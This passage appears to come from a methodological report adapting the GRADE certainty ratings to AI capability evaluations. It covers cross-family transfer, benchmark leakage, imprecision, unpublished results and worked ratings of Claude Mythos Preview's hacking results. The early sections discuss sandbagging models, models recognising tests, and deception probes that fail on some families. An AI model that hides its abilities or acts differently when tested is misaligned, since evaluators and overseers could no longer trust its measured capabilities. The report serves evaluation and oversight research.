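One correct example restored the performance of both sandbagging models in Taylor and colleagues' auditing game, but both came from Llama 3.3 70B, so this is direct evidence about only one family. The researchers also tried adding noise after the game, which showed some promise, but they found no strong evidence that it would have changed the auditors' result. A detector that works on models told to hide an ability may do worse on models trained to hide it.

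Probes are harder to move between families, because two models represent the same information with different internal numbers. Researchers can get around this by describing each internal state in terms of its similarity to a shared set of reference examples. *Rift* (2026) used this approach for a deception probe, which transferred well across six pairings of families, with an average score of 0.933 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. However, the result was more fragile when the paper controlled for prompt length, so the probe may have responded partly to how the prompts were written.

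In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), probes for correct mathematical answers transferred between models with little loss in performance. On a test of truthfulness, however, every probe transferred from another model performed near chance on Llama 3.2 3B, even though a probe built for that model worked well. This failure is worrying because an evaluator who had only a transferred probe could have wrongly concluded that the model lacked the relevant information.

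### Recognition of tests

Studies disagree about whether larger models are better at recognising tests. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reported that this ability increased regularly with size, based on 15 models from four families. It excluded Qwen because of anomalous results and concerns about contamination.

*Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) included Qwen and tested more sizes within some families. Manek used probes to distinguish descriptions of tests from descriptions of real use, with scores again on a scale where 0.5 is chance.

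| Family | Probe score, from smallest model to largest |
|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 (six sizes) | 0.71, 0.79, 0.79, 0.69, 0.75, 0.73 |
| Gemma 2 (three sizes) | 0.76, 0.66, 0.59 |

Test recognition rose and fell in Qwen and declined steadily in Gemma. Two checks found no sign that Qwen had memorised the benchmark. Probe results also differed from the models' own answers. The smallest Llama 3.2 model had the highest probe score, 0.87, but was right only 51% of the time when asked directly. These are small, older models, so the results are weak evidence of how well current models recognise tests, but they are a good reason not to extrapolate a trend from one family to another.

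### Leaked answers

Leaks are common across families. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested whether four base models, from the DeepSeek, Hy3, MiMo and ERNIE families, could reproduce items from the reading test DROP. The models each reproduced 7.7% to 12.5% of the items by the loosest of three criteria and 1.9% to 3.3% by the strictest. These figures measure exposure, not its effect on scores.

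The effect of contamination on scores varies between benchmarks even for one model. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on six whole benchmarks, three times over. Its average score was 10.8 points higher than that of a version trained only on clean data, but it gained 18 points on one mathematics competition and nothing on another. Raters who applied the 10.8-point average to a Llama model would be guessing that the effect is similar in a different model family and on the benchmark they are grading.

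Changing the scaffold makes less difference. *BenchChecker* (2026) removed contaminated tasks from the results of leading coding agents. Seven agents that used Claude 4 models in different scaffolds lost 8% to 11% of their SWE-bench Verified success rates. Losses reached 55.9% on Multi-SWE-bench, a harder benchmark whose leading agents used older models. Because both the models and the tasks differ, these results don't show how much of the larger loss is due to each.

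Leaks can also show up differently across model families. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) asked models to forecast events, some of which had happened before the models' training ended. Every model with enough such questions was more accurate on them, by up to 26 percentage points. Gemini models also gave much more extreme probabilities on those questions, as if they remembered the outcomes. Anthropic's models had a similar gain in accuracy, but their probabilities were no more extreme. A detector based on unusual confidence would therefore catch the leak in Gemini but miss it in Claude.

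*The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026) applied two statistical detectors to Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and Llama 3.2. On the arithmetic benchmark GSM8K, one detector flagged Qwen and Llama but not Gemma. Google may have kept the benchmark out of Gemma's training data, or the detector may work less well on Gemma. The researchers could not check, because none of the three developers fully discloses its training data.

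### Test items that favour a family

Even without a leak, a question may be easier for one family than for another of equal overall ability. Psychometricians call this differential item functioning. Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, looked for it in five ordinary benchmarks, using thousands of models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Phi families. Their analysis can be written as:

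log-odds of a correct answer = ability on that kind of item + easiness of the item + family effect

Researchers kept the half of the items with the smallest family effects and rescored models whose owners had played no part in choosing those items. Overall rankings barely changed, but many pairs of models from different families that had scored within one percentage point of each other swapped places. On MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, 47.1% of these pairs swapped, compared with 18.5% when the researchers kept a random half of the items. Three other benchmarks showed the same pattern and one did not.

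No model family gained consistently, so raters cannot correct for family effects by adding a few points to one company's scores. The effects were real, since they reappeared in a separate set of models, but the researchers found no type of content that explained them. Close pairs within a family also swapped places more often than expected from random selection, though less often than pairs from different families.

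The form of the answer can also affect a model's score. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) analysed 1,348 models and found that performance often depended on which answer was correct, such as "Yes" or "No". This pattern was stronger when scoring used option labels such as A and B than when it used the text of the options. A model may therefore look more capable than another partly because it favours the letter that happens to be correct.

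Such analyses need many models from each family, so evaluators would struggle to repeat them for most dangerous-capability tests. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) planned one for HarmBench, a test of whether models refuse harmful requests. Only OpenAI, with 21 models, and Anthropic, with 11, had enough for a stable comparison between named developers. Until better evidence exists, raters should not place two models on opposite sides of a threshold based on a one-point difference between families.

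### Predicting the effect in a new family

When researchers have measured an effect in several model families, a prediction interval gives the range of effects raters might expect in the next one. In an invented example, better elicitation raises scores by exactly 4, 6, 9 and 21 points in four families that started from similar scores. The average gain is 10 points and the standard deviation is 7.6.

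prediction interval = average ± t × standard deviation × √(1 + 1 ÷ number of families)

With four families, t is 3.18 for a 95% prediction interval, so the interval is 10 ± 27, or about −17 to 37 points. It is wide even though every gain was measured without error, because four families are too few to estimate well how much families differ. A confidence interval for the average gain would be narrower, from −2 to 22 points, but raters want to predict the gain for one new family.

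Suppose a model in a fifth family scores 15% and the threshold is 40%. Adding the average gain gives 25%, which is below the threshold, but adding 37 points, the top of the range, gives 52%. So we can't rule out from the four studies that better elicitation would take the model over the threshold. The negative end of the range matters less here, because an evaluator who got a worse score with a new method could go back to the old one.

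Adding more families would narrow the interval only up to a point. With 20 families and the same average and spread, it would still run from −6 to 26, because the families themselves differ. If the starting scores differ a lot, raters should calculate the interval in log-odds and then convert its ends.

The formula also assumes that the families are a random sample and that their gains follow a bell curve. Neither assumption is likely to hold exactly. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025), which makes a similar assumption, calls its families a "working grouping" rather than a random sample of all possible families. Raters should treat the interval as a rough guide to how wrong an extrapolation could be.

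### Families that are not independent

Different developers train on much of the same public text and use similar methods. Some also train models on the output of another company's model, a form of distillation. Two families may therefore share abilities, leaked answers or ways of responding to a test. An audit can also mix families, as when the auditors in Taylor and colleagues' game trained Llama models on answers from Claude Opus 4.1.

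If Model B learned from Model A's output, raters can probably infer more about B from evidence about A than they otherwise could. But when they want to draw a conclusion about Model C, studies of A and B count for less than two independent confirmations.

Suppose half of the variation in gains comes from something the four tested families have in common, such as training text. The invented prediction interval of −17 to 37 then holds only if the fifth family has it too. Otherwise the interval widens to about −34 to 54, because gains varied less among the four families than they would among unrelated ones.

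Researchers can exclude models they know are related. Zheng and Yang repeated their analysis without models whose names marked them as merged, distilled or otherwise derived from others, and the results held. But raters can't tell everything a model was trained on from its name, so they should ask developers whether they used another model's output. If developers did, raters should count closely related families as one.

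### Proposed rules and verdicts

These studies support reversing GRADE's default for the size of an effect and for detectors, but not for the presence of a threat. The proposed rules are:

- **Presence and direction:** Raters do not lower certainty if the threat works in a way that does not depend on the family. Leaked answers, for example, tend to raise any model's score.
- **Size:** Raters do not lower certainty if the claim would hold across the whole prediction interval. They lower it one level if the claim would hold for the average effect but not across the interval, and two levels if only one family has been studied.
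- **Remedies and detectors:** Raters count a negative result as a check only if the method has found known cases in the same family. Otherwise, they treat the check as missing when they assess risk of bias, and do not lower certainty again for indirectness.

The size rule applies only when a claim about a model depends on figures from another model family. If the model has clearly passed a threshold in its own tests, that result needs no support from another family.

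| Threat | Do presence and direction transfer? | Does size transfer? | Does the remedy or detector transfer? | Main gap in the evidence above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak elicitation | Yes | No | Only the general advice to try several methods | One model each from Google and OpenAI |
| Sensitivity to prompts | Partly, since some models barely respond | No, even within a family | Evaluators should adapt prompts to each model | Small samples and ordinary tasks |
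| Poor match of model and scaffold | Presence yes, but the best scaffold may change | No | Evaluators should compare scaffolds for each model | Teams chose their own pairs |
| Sandbagging | It is possible in many families | No | Noise shows promise, and one-example training has support from Llama | Models that sandbag without instruction or special training |
| Recognition of tests | Presence yes, but not its trend with size | No | Probes need checking on each family | Large, current models |
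| Leaked answers | Yes | No, and it also varies by benchmark | Fresh items should work for any family, but statistical detectors may not | Developers' actual training data |
| Items that favour a family | Presence yes, but the favoured family changes | No | Analysts can repeat the method if they have enough models | Tests of dangerous capabilities |

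## Imprecision and unpublished results

An unbiased test of the right model can still include too few tasks to show whether the model is above or below a threshold. Raters can also misjudge the evidence when some results are unpublished. GRADE covers these problems under its last two domains, imprecision and publication bias.

### When Core GRADE lowers certainty for imprecision

Raters lower certainty by one level if the 95% confidence interval crosses the threshold, and usually by two if it includes both an important benefit and an important harm. Guyatt and colleagues describe a review of patients with vasculitis, an inflammation of the blood vessels, who took either a reduced or a standard dose of corticosteroids. The reduced dose led to 21 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients, but the interval ran from 60 fewer to 36 more. If 10 deaths per 1,000 is the smallest important difference, the interval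 includes both an important benefit and an important harm. Raters therefore have low certainty that the reduced dose brings an important benefit, even before they consider any other domain.

Raters unsure whether to lower the rating by one level or two can ask whether the conclusion should say "likely" (one level) or "may" (two levels). Guyatt and colleagues think "may" is clearly the better word for the vasculitis result. "May" also suits the laboratory trial with novices, where the interval for the main outcome included both a large loss and a large gain from using AI.

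A narrower interval can also mislead if the effect is very large and the sample is small, because such results often disappear when other researchers repeat the study. If a treatment seems to cut a risk by more than 30% or 40%, raters therefore compare the number of patients with the optimal information size, which is the number a single adequate trial would need. They calculate this size for a more modest effect, usually a 20% or 25% reduction.

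Suppose 20% of untreated patients die, and raters want a trial that could detect a fall to 15%. With the usual error rates (a 5% chance of a false positive and a 20% chance of missing a real effect), the calculation is:

patients per group = 7.84 × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.15 × 0.85) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 900

Raters would lower certainty by one level if all the trials together had fewer than about 1,800 patients. For outcomes measured on a scale, such as pain, the rule-of-thumb threshold is 800 patients in total.

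By a similar calculation, an evaluator needs about 7.84 × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 0.1², or 196, independent tasks to distinguish a single model's true score of 60% from a threshold of 50%. This number is useful for planning a test, but having fewer tasks is a weaker reason to lower certainty than a small sample is in medicine, because it is ordinary for a model to solve 90% of a set of tasks but hard to believe that a drug prevents 90% of deaths. The proposed adaptation lowers certainty for a small sample only if the interval crosses the threshold, or if evaluators selected a result because it was high, for example by picking the best scaffold, and did not retest it.

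### More tasks or more runs

Evaluators can collect more data by adding tasks or repeating the ones they have. New tasks usually help more, because a model tends to succeed or fail consistently on a given task. METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of tasks that take a human expert 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The uncertainty in an average score has a part from the choice of tasks and a part from luck in each run:

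(standard error)² = variance between tasks ÷ tasks + variance between runs ÷ (tasks × runs per task)

Suppose a model follows GPT-5's pattern and succeeds half the time on the mixed tasks. Its average score is 50%, the variance between tasks is 0.167 and the variance between runs is 0.083.

| Test | Total runs | Standard error (points) | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 tasks, 1 run each | 30 | 9.1 | 32% to 68% |
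| 30 tasks, 6 runs each | 180 | 7.8 | 35% to 65% |
| 30 tasks, unlimited runs | Unlimited | 7.5 | 35% to 65% |
| 180 tasks, 1 run each | 180 | 3.7 | 43% to 57% |

Making six times as many runs on the same tasks barely narrows the interval, but making that number of runs on new tasks cuts it by more than half. Repeated runs are still necessary if the claim depends on how reliably the model does each task. If the claim is only about those 30 tasks, the variance between tasks doesn't matter, so six runs each would give a standard error of about 2 points.

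Tasks can also resemble each other. Ten hacking tasks built around the same software flaw give less information than ten built around different flaws, because a model that can exploit the flaw once can probably do it again. The design effect measures how much information is lost:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × r

The design effect is 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of tasks in each group and r is the correlation between results in the same group. With 100 tasks in groups of 10 and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3, or 3.7, so the tasks provide about as much information as 100/3.7, or 27, independent tasks. A score of 50% would then have an interval of roughly 31% to 69%. An evaluator who treated all 100 tasks as independent would get 40% to 60% instead. If the decision threshold is 35%, only the wider interval includes it, so that evaluator would miss the need to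 lower certainty.

METR accounts for related tasks when it estimates time horizons. Its suite had about 230 tasks in about 80 families, with 1 to 20 tasks in each (METR, 2026). METR divides each task's weight by the square root of the size of its family, so a family of 16 counts as much as four unrelated tasks. Its bootstrap draws families first, then tasks within them, then attempts. An evaluator who skipped the draw of families would get intervals that are too narrow.

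### What zero successes can rule out

Evaluators sometimes report that a model failed every task, as if its success rate were zero. But a model with a low success rate can easily fail 20 tasks in a row. The one-sided 95% upper limit is the highest success rate that would still produce no successes 5% of the time:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 20 independent tasks, this gives about 14%.

| Independent tasks, no successes | Upper limit on the success rate |
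|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 50 | 6% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

If the 100 tasks come in groups of 10 with a correlation of 0.3 within each group, they provide only about as much information as 27 independent tasks, so the upper limit is closer to 11% than 3%.

Whether 14% is low enough depends on the threshold. If a developer would act only when a model solves half the tasks, 20 failures give raters no reason to lower certainty for imprecision. But if the claim is that an attacker with 50 attempts at one target has less than a 5% chance of success, the success rate per attempt has to be below about 0.1%. An evaluator would need about 2,900 failed attempts in a row to establish that with 95% confidence. Few evaluators could run that many, so most would have to look for other evidence, such as how far the model gets before it fails.

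The limit also covers only bad luck, not refusals or weak elicitation.

### GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon

In November 2025, METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 162 minutes, with a 95% interval from 75 to 350 minutes. Most of the uncertainty came from the choice of tasks. If a developer would add protections at a time horizon of four hours (an illustrative threshold), raters would be rating an inability claim, because the estimate is below 240 minutes. They would lower certainty by one level because the interval extends past the threshold. If the threshold were eight hours, the whole interval would be below it, and raters would not lower certainty for imprecision.

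The second result is less secure than it looks because it may depend on how cheating is scored. METR had counted successful cheating as failure. When it counted cheating as success, as the proposed adaptation does for inability claims, the estimate rose to 230 minutes. If the top of the interval rose in proportion, it would be about 497 minutes, just past the eight-hour (480-minute) threshold. Excluding seven faulty tasks also raised the estimate, but only to 208 minutes. Scaling the interval in the same way would put its top at about 450 minutes, below the threshold.

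A change of tasks can have a larger effect. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded the suite from 170 tasks to 228, and GPT-5's estimated time horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214. The new estimate was still inside the old interval of 68 to 281 minutes, so that interval was a fair indication of the uncertainty. Adding long tasks also made some estimates more precise. For Claude Opus 4.5, the top of the interval fell from 4.4 times the best estimate to 2.3 times.

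These intervals treat the time a human needs for each task as known, although METR often has only one or two human attempts, or an educated guess. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, accounted for this uncertainty and found that the intervals became 14% wider. A systematic error would matter much more, because the time horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 if the people METR timed were all unusually fast or slow by about as much as individuals typically differ. Raters can include random error in the interval, but should consider systematic error under risk of bias, because timing more people of the same kind would not remove it.

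Equal ratios of time also don't represent equal gains in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results from 26 AI models and found that tasks lasting 2 to 30 minutes differ little in difficulty for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. A threshold between 2 and 30 minutes would be a poor choice, since a small improvement in ability could carry a model well past it.

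### When models solve nearly every task

In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon as about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The task suite was nearly saturated, meaning the strongest models solved almost everything in it. It had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those.

In a saturated test, a few tasks can determine the result. When METR left out the tasks it had made public, its estimate for Opus 4.6 fell from about 12 hours to just over 7, almost entirely because of a few machine-learning research problems. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them.

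Even failures on easy tasks can distort the estimate. METR fits a curve to each model's results:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (task length ÷ time horizon)^slope)

Opus 4.6 occasionally failed tasks that take a person less than 15 minutes. When METR changed those failures to successes, the model's estimated time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the changed results were strictly better. Without the failures on easy tasks, the fitted curve was steeper and dropped to 50% success at a shorter task length. Fitting other reasonable curves changed the estimate by a factor of about 1.5.

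Saturation weakens the upper bound of an interval more than the lower bound, so it affects capability and inability claims differently. The thresholds in this table are illustrative.

| Model | Interval (hours) | Threshold (hours) | Claim | Reduction for imprecision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 1.3 to 5.8 | 4 | Below the threshold | One level |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 1.3 to 5.8 | 8 | Below the threshold | None |
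| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5.3 to 66 | 4 | Above the threshold | None |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5.3 to 66 | 8 | Above the threshold | One level |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5.3 to 66 | 24 | Below the threshold | One level |

If a developer would add safeguards at eight hours and withhold the model at 24 hours, the interval for Opus 4.6 crosses both thresholds. The proposed adaptation would then lower certainty by two levels, because the data are consistent with doing nothing, adding safeguards or withholding the model.

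In May 2026, METR warned that it could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours with its existing task suite, and it has since added longer tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, find that public models' skills relevant to AI research are still improving quickly but getting harder to measure. METR's original plot showed time horizons doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). At that rate, time horizons would grow from 350 minutes to the eight-hour threshold in about eight weeks.

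The update also includes tasks that require judgment. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful, although the newest models were "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. People have to score them, so collecting enough results for a narrow interval is expensive.

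Adding harder tasks to a test only postpones saturation, when models solve nearly all of them. If a model solves all 20 tasks in a test, raters can be 95% confident that it would solve at least 86% of similar tasks, but they learn little about harder ones. Raters should treat a threshold beyond the hardest test task as a problem of indirectness, not imprecision, because testing more tasks of the same difficulty would not show whether the model reaches the threshold.

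### Missing results

GRADE raters suspect that some results are unpublished when most of the evidence comes from small trials funded by companies with a stake in the result. A company has a reason not to publish a disappointing trial, and few outsiders will notice if a small one never appears. Raters can seldom prove that results are missing, but if they strongly suspect it, they normally lower the certainty rating by one level.

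Much of the evidence on dangerous capabilities comes from developers that test their own models, choose which results to publish and profit when they release the models. An evaluation that takes a few days is easier to leave unpublished than a small clinical trial. If a model's true score is exactly at the threshold and a developer runs five independent tests, each with an even chance of putting the model below it, there is about a 97% chance that at least one will. The developer could then support an inability claim by publishing only that test, even if every figure it reported was accurate.

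A developer may have reason to omit low scores rather than high ones, for example if it wants to sell the model for security work. Raters therefore have to ask which results the developer had reason to omit, and whether those results could make the claim false. If someone has verified that a model broke into a network once, unreported failures barely weaken the claim that it can. But an unreported success could refute a claim that a model can't break into a network.

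Results can be missing for reasons other than selective reporting. METR publishes a time horizon once a model is public and it has an estimate it is confident in, but it lacks the capacity to test every release. In May 2026 it had no published estimate for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. Because METR is open about this and applies the same policy to every model, raters have little reason to suspect that it hid unwelcome results.

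### What developers leave out of their reports

A report can also mislead by giving a conclusion without its uncertainty. In August 2026, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version, which METR had read, gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also thought it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

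The public statement matched the best estimate but left out the information a rater needs to judge imprecision. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models in question was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February 2026 report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey with a small sample and insufficiently detailed questions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that much of the evidence, including internal tests and monitoring, was not public. Anthropic had not asked METR to comment on any specific redactions, and METR did not assess whether the company was right to leave this evidence out. A report with no redactions can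 therefore still omit most of what a reader would need to check it.

### Control over independent evaluators

Developers can also control what outside evaluators publish. METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's report. Readers cannot tell whether OpenAI removed anything unfavourable, so they cannot treat the report as fully independent evidence. METR also relied on unverified assurances from OpenAI, such as that nobody had artificially suppressed the model's relevant capabilities.

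METR had better terms for its study of whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked at the company for over eleven weeks, held about 15 interviews and took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted material.

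METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusion, that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

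The public part of the evidence is imprecise. Scores on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave values from 1.1 to 2.9, and an analysis that included models from all developers gave 1.4. If the threshold is a doubling, a reader with only these figures should lower certainty for imprecision. The redacted evidence might justify more confidence, but METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations.

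### The case for withholding evidence

Anthropic said its redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. This is a serious reason, because a full account of how a company accelerated its research could help rivals do the same before anyone has adequate safeguards. Other evidence is sensitive too, since transcripts of a successful biology test could help someone make a weapon, and published test items can leak into training data.

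However, the same redactions can protect a company's business as well as the public, and outsiders cannot tell which motive mattered more. A developer has good security reasons to withhold a working attack or a training method, but rarely has equally good ones to withhold the number of tests it ran, how many crossed a threshold or how wide the intervals were. There are exceptions, since METR found that it could not describe some of Anthropic's redactions clearly without revealing sensitive information.

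Raters can accept that a company was right to withhold a result and still lower their certainty, because a good reason for secrecy does not strengthen the public evidence. GRADE similarly separates certainty about a drug's benefit from the decision to recommend it. The proposed rules depend on who has seen the missing evidence.

| Situation | Reduction for publication bias |
|---|---|
| The developer listed its tests in advance and published a result for each | None |
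| An independent evaluator saw all the results and could say freely whether the missing ones weaken the claim | None, if the evaluator says they do not |
| Nobody independent saw the missing results, and the developer had reason to omit ones that would weaken the claim | One level |
| Results are missing for a stated reason unrelated to what they showed | None |

In the second situation, it would help to publish two ratings. The evaluator would rate all the evidence, and outside raters would rate only the public part. A large difference between the ratings would show readers how much they are taking on trust.

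### Reporting standards, pre-registration and access

STREAM, a reporting standard proposed in 2025, sets out what developers should disclose about their evaluations and includes a short template. It began with tests of chemical and biological capabilities. The standard makes omissions from a published evaluation easier to spot. For example, if a report has no entry for the number of tasks, raters know that they cannot calculate an interval. But a developer could still report some tests in full and leave others unpublished.

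Pre-registration addresses that problem by having researchers record what they will measure and how they will analyse it before they see the results. Researchers in the novice laboratory trial did this for their main outcome, and PREP-Eval applies pre-registration to AI evaluations. For the adapted method, the most useful things to record would be the full list of planned tests, the decision threshold, the number of tasks and runs, and the rule for counting cheating. Anyone could then compare the list with the published results.

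Evaluators cannot plan everything in advance, because good elicitation requires trial and error. They could leave that stage open and register the final test once they have settled on a scaffold and prompts. A developer could also deposit a confidential plan with a regulator or an outside evaluator, who would later check whether all the results had appeared. This would protect sensitive details without letting the developer drop a test unnoticed. It would not stop a developer from running private trials first and registering only the tests it expected to go well, so whoever holds the plan would also need access to the developer's records.

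Wider access for evaluators is therefore the most important remedy when the evidence has to stay secret. METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and assessed the redactions in the public version. An evaluator with this access can check whether the redacted material changes the conclusion, which no reporting template makes possible. But evaluators who need a developer's permission for their next study may hesitate to criticise it. They would be more independent if they had a guaranteed right to publish their certainty rating, even when the developer can redact the evidence behind it.

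## Two claims rated from start to finish

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave it only to selected organisations, mainly because it was so good at hacking. Raters can use the adapted method to check how well public evidence supports that concern. They can also use it to check a reassuring claim, that AI models from mid-2025 give novices no important help with laboratory biology.

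### Stating the claims about Mythos Preview

A hacker has to find a flaw in a program and then write an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to do something the program should not allow. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence, concluded that Mythos Preview was a large advance in exploiting known flaws, but that it was unclear how much better it was than earlier models at finding new ones.

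Both conclusions compare Mythos Preview with earlier models, so the claims to rate do too. The first claim is that, with safeguards off and for the same effort, Mythos Preview can exploit at least twice as many known flaws in widely used software as the best model available before it. The second is that, under the same conditions, it can find at least twice as many new flaws in such software. The factor of two is an illustrative threshold.

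The starting levels proposed earlier do not cover comparisons between two models. Such a comparison can reasonably start at high certainty if evaluators gave both models the same tasks and limits and verified the successes. It should start at low certainty if organisations used the models at different times and with different amounts of effort, as in an uplift study without random assignment.

### Exploiting known flaws

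*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents 898 known flaws in ordinary programs, the Linux kernel and V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Agents had two hours per flaw to break in and read a secret string. An AI judge then checked whether they had used the intended flaw. The researchers later repeated the tasks each model had solved, this time with standard defences switched on.

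*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports Anthropic's results on ExploitBench, a set of 41 flaws in the V8 engine, with the engine's own defences on. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's tests on flaws in the Firefox browser. The last row of the table is from AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, which used a simulated attack on a company network.

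| Test | Mythos Preview | Best earlier model tested |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitGym, defences off | 157 of 898 flaws | 54 (GPT-5.4) |
| ExploitGym, defences on | 45 of 898 flaws | 3 (GPT-5.4) |
| ExploitBench, full control of the engine | 21 of 41 flaws | 0 in the same scaffold |
| Firefox | 181 working exploits | 2 (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| AISI's network | 22 of 32 steps on average | 16 (Claude Opus 4.6) |

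This evidence starts at high certainty, because most of it comes from controlled comparisons with verified successes.

**Risk of bias.** Anthropic ran its own models on both benchmarks, although ExploitBench's creators checked the results and transcripts. Wang and colleagues say that Mythos Preview had an extra file of instructions in ExploitGym, but Cheng and colleagues say that every model had identical prompts. Only one AI judge scored Anthropic's models. Experts audited 58 attempts and found that the judge had wrongly accepted 2 of the 28 that used a different flaw. At a rate of 2 errors in 58 attempts, about 5 of Mythos Preview's 157 successes would be wrong.

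GPT-5.4's score may also be too low, because it refused 36 tasks. If it had solved all of them, its total would have been 90, and Mythos Preview's lead would have fallen to a factor of 1.7. But GPT-5.4 solved only 6% of the other tasks, so it would probably have solved two or three of the 36. With defences on, Mythos Preview's lead is too large for any of these problems to explain.

Mythos Preview may also have succeeded by recalling solutions from its training data. Carlini and colleagues noticed that it sometimes referred to published solutions when it attacked known flaws. However, Anthropic also tested it on 12 smart contracts (programs that hold cryptocurrency) whose flaws became public after every tested model's training data ended. Mythos Preview was the only model to exploit all 12 in simulation. Raters therefore do not lower certainty for bias.

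**Inconsistency.** Only AISI's result puts the lead below a factor of two, and it measures progress through a long attack instead of the number of flaws exploited. Mythos Preview completed that attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and no earlier model had completed it. AISI had also tested an early version. AISI reports in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that a newer version completed the same network in 6 of 10 attempts and a second network in 3 of 10. Epoch AI thinks confusion between the two versions explains why some people saw little difference between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's own index, which combines about fifteen benchmarks, puts the newer version seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval from 3 to 13 months. Raters therefore do not lower certainty for inconsistency.

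**Indirectness.** The flaws and the software were real, but the tests left out some of the protection real systems have. The Firefox tests did not include the browser's outer sandbox, and full control in ExploitBench is roughly equivalent to controlling one browser tab. AISI could not be certain whether the model could attack well-defended systems. In ExploitGym, switching on defences increased Mythos Preview's lead from about 3 times to 15 times, which suggests that the lead might survive in real systems, though it would disappear if further defences stopped every model. Raters lower certainty by one level.

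**Imprecision.** With defences on, the 15-fold lead has an approximate 95% interval from 4.7 to 48. Some of the flaws are related, but the interval's lower end would fall to 2 only if the 898 flaws gave about as much information as 300 independent ones. Raters therefore do not lower the certainty rating.

**Publication bias.** Outside researchers designed both benchmarks and published the scores of several developers' models, so raters have little reason to suspect that important results are missing.

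The final rating is moderate for software as people actually use it. For a claim limited to the test programs, certainty would stay high.

### Finding new flaws

The claim to rate here is that Mythos Preview finds at least twice as many new flaws as earlier models for the same effort. Certainty is high for the absolute claim that it can find serious new flaws. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update on the programme that gave selected organisations access to the model, reviewers had assessed 1,752 flaws in open-source software that the model had rated as high or critical severity. The reviewers, most of them from independent security firms, confirmed that 90.6% of the flaws were real and 62.4% were as serious as the model had rated them.

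Anthropic came closest to a controlled comparison when it ran each model once on each of about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes at the two lowest of five severity levels, and Opus 4.6 caused roughly 250 to 275. That is 2.2 to 2.4 times as many crashes for Mythos Preview, with an approximate interval from 1.9 to 2.8, so raters lower certainty by one level for imprecision.

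They lower the rating by two more levels for indirectness, to very low. Opus 4.6 may not have been the best earlier model, since GPT-5.4 solved more than three times as many ExploitGym tasks. The models also had the same number of runs but not the same budget, so a lead of just over two could disappear if Mythos Preview used more budget per run.

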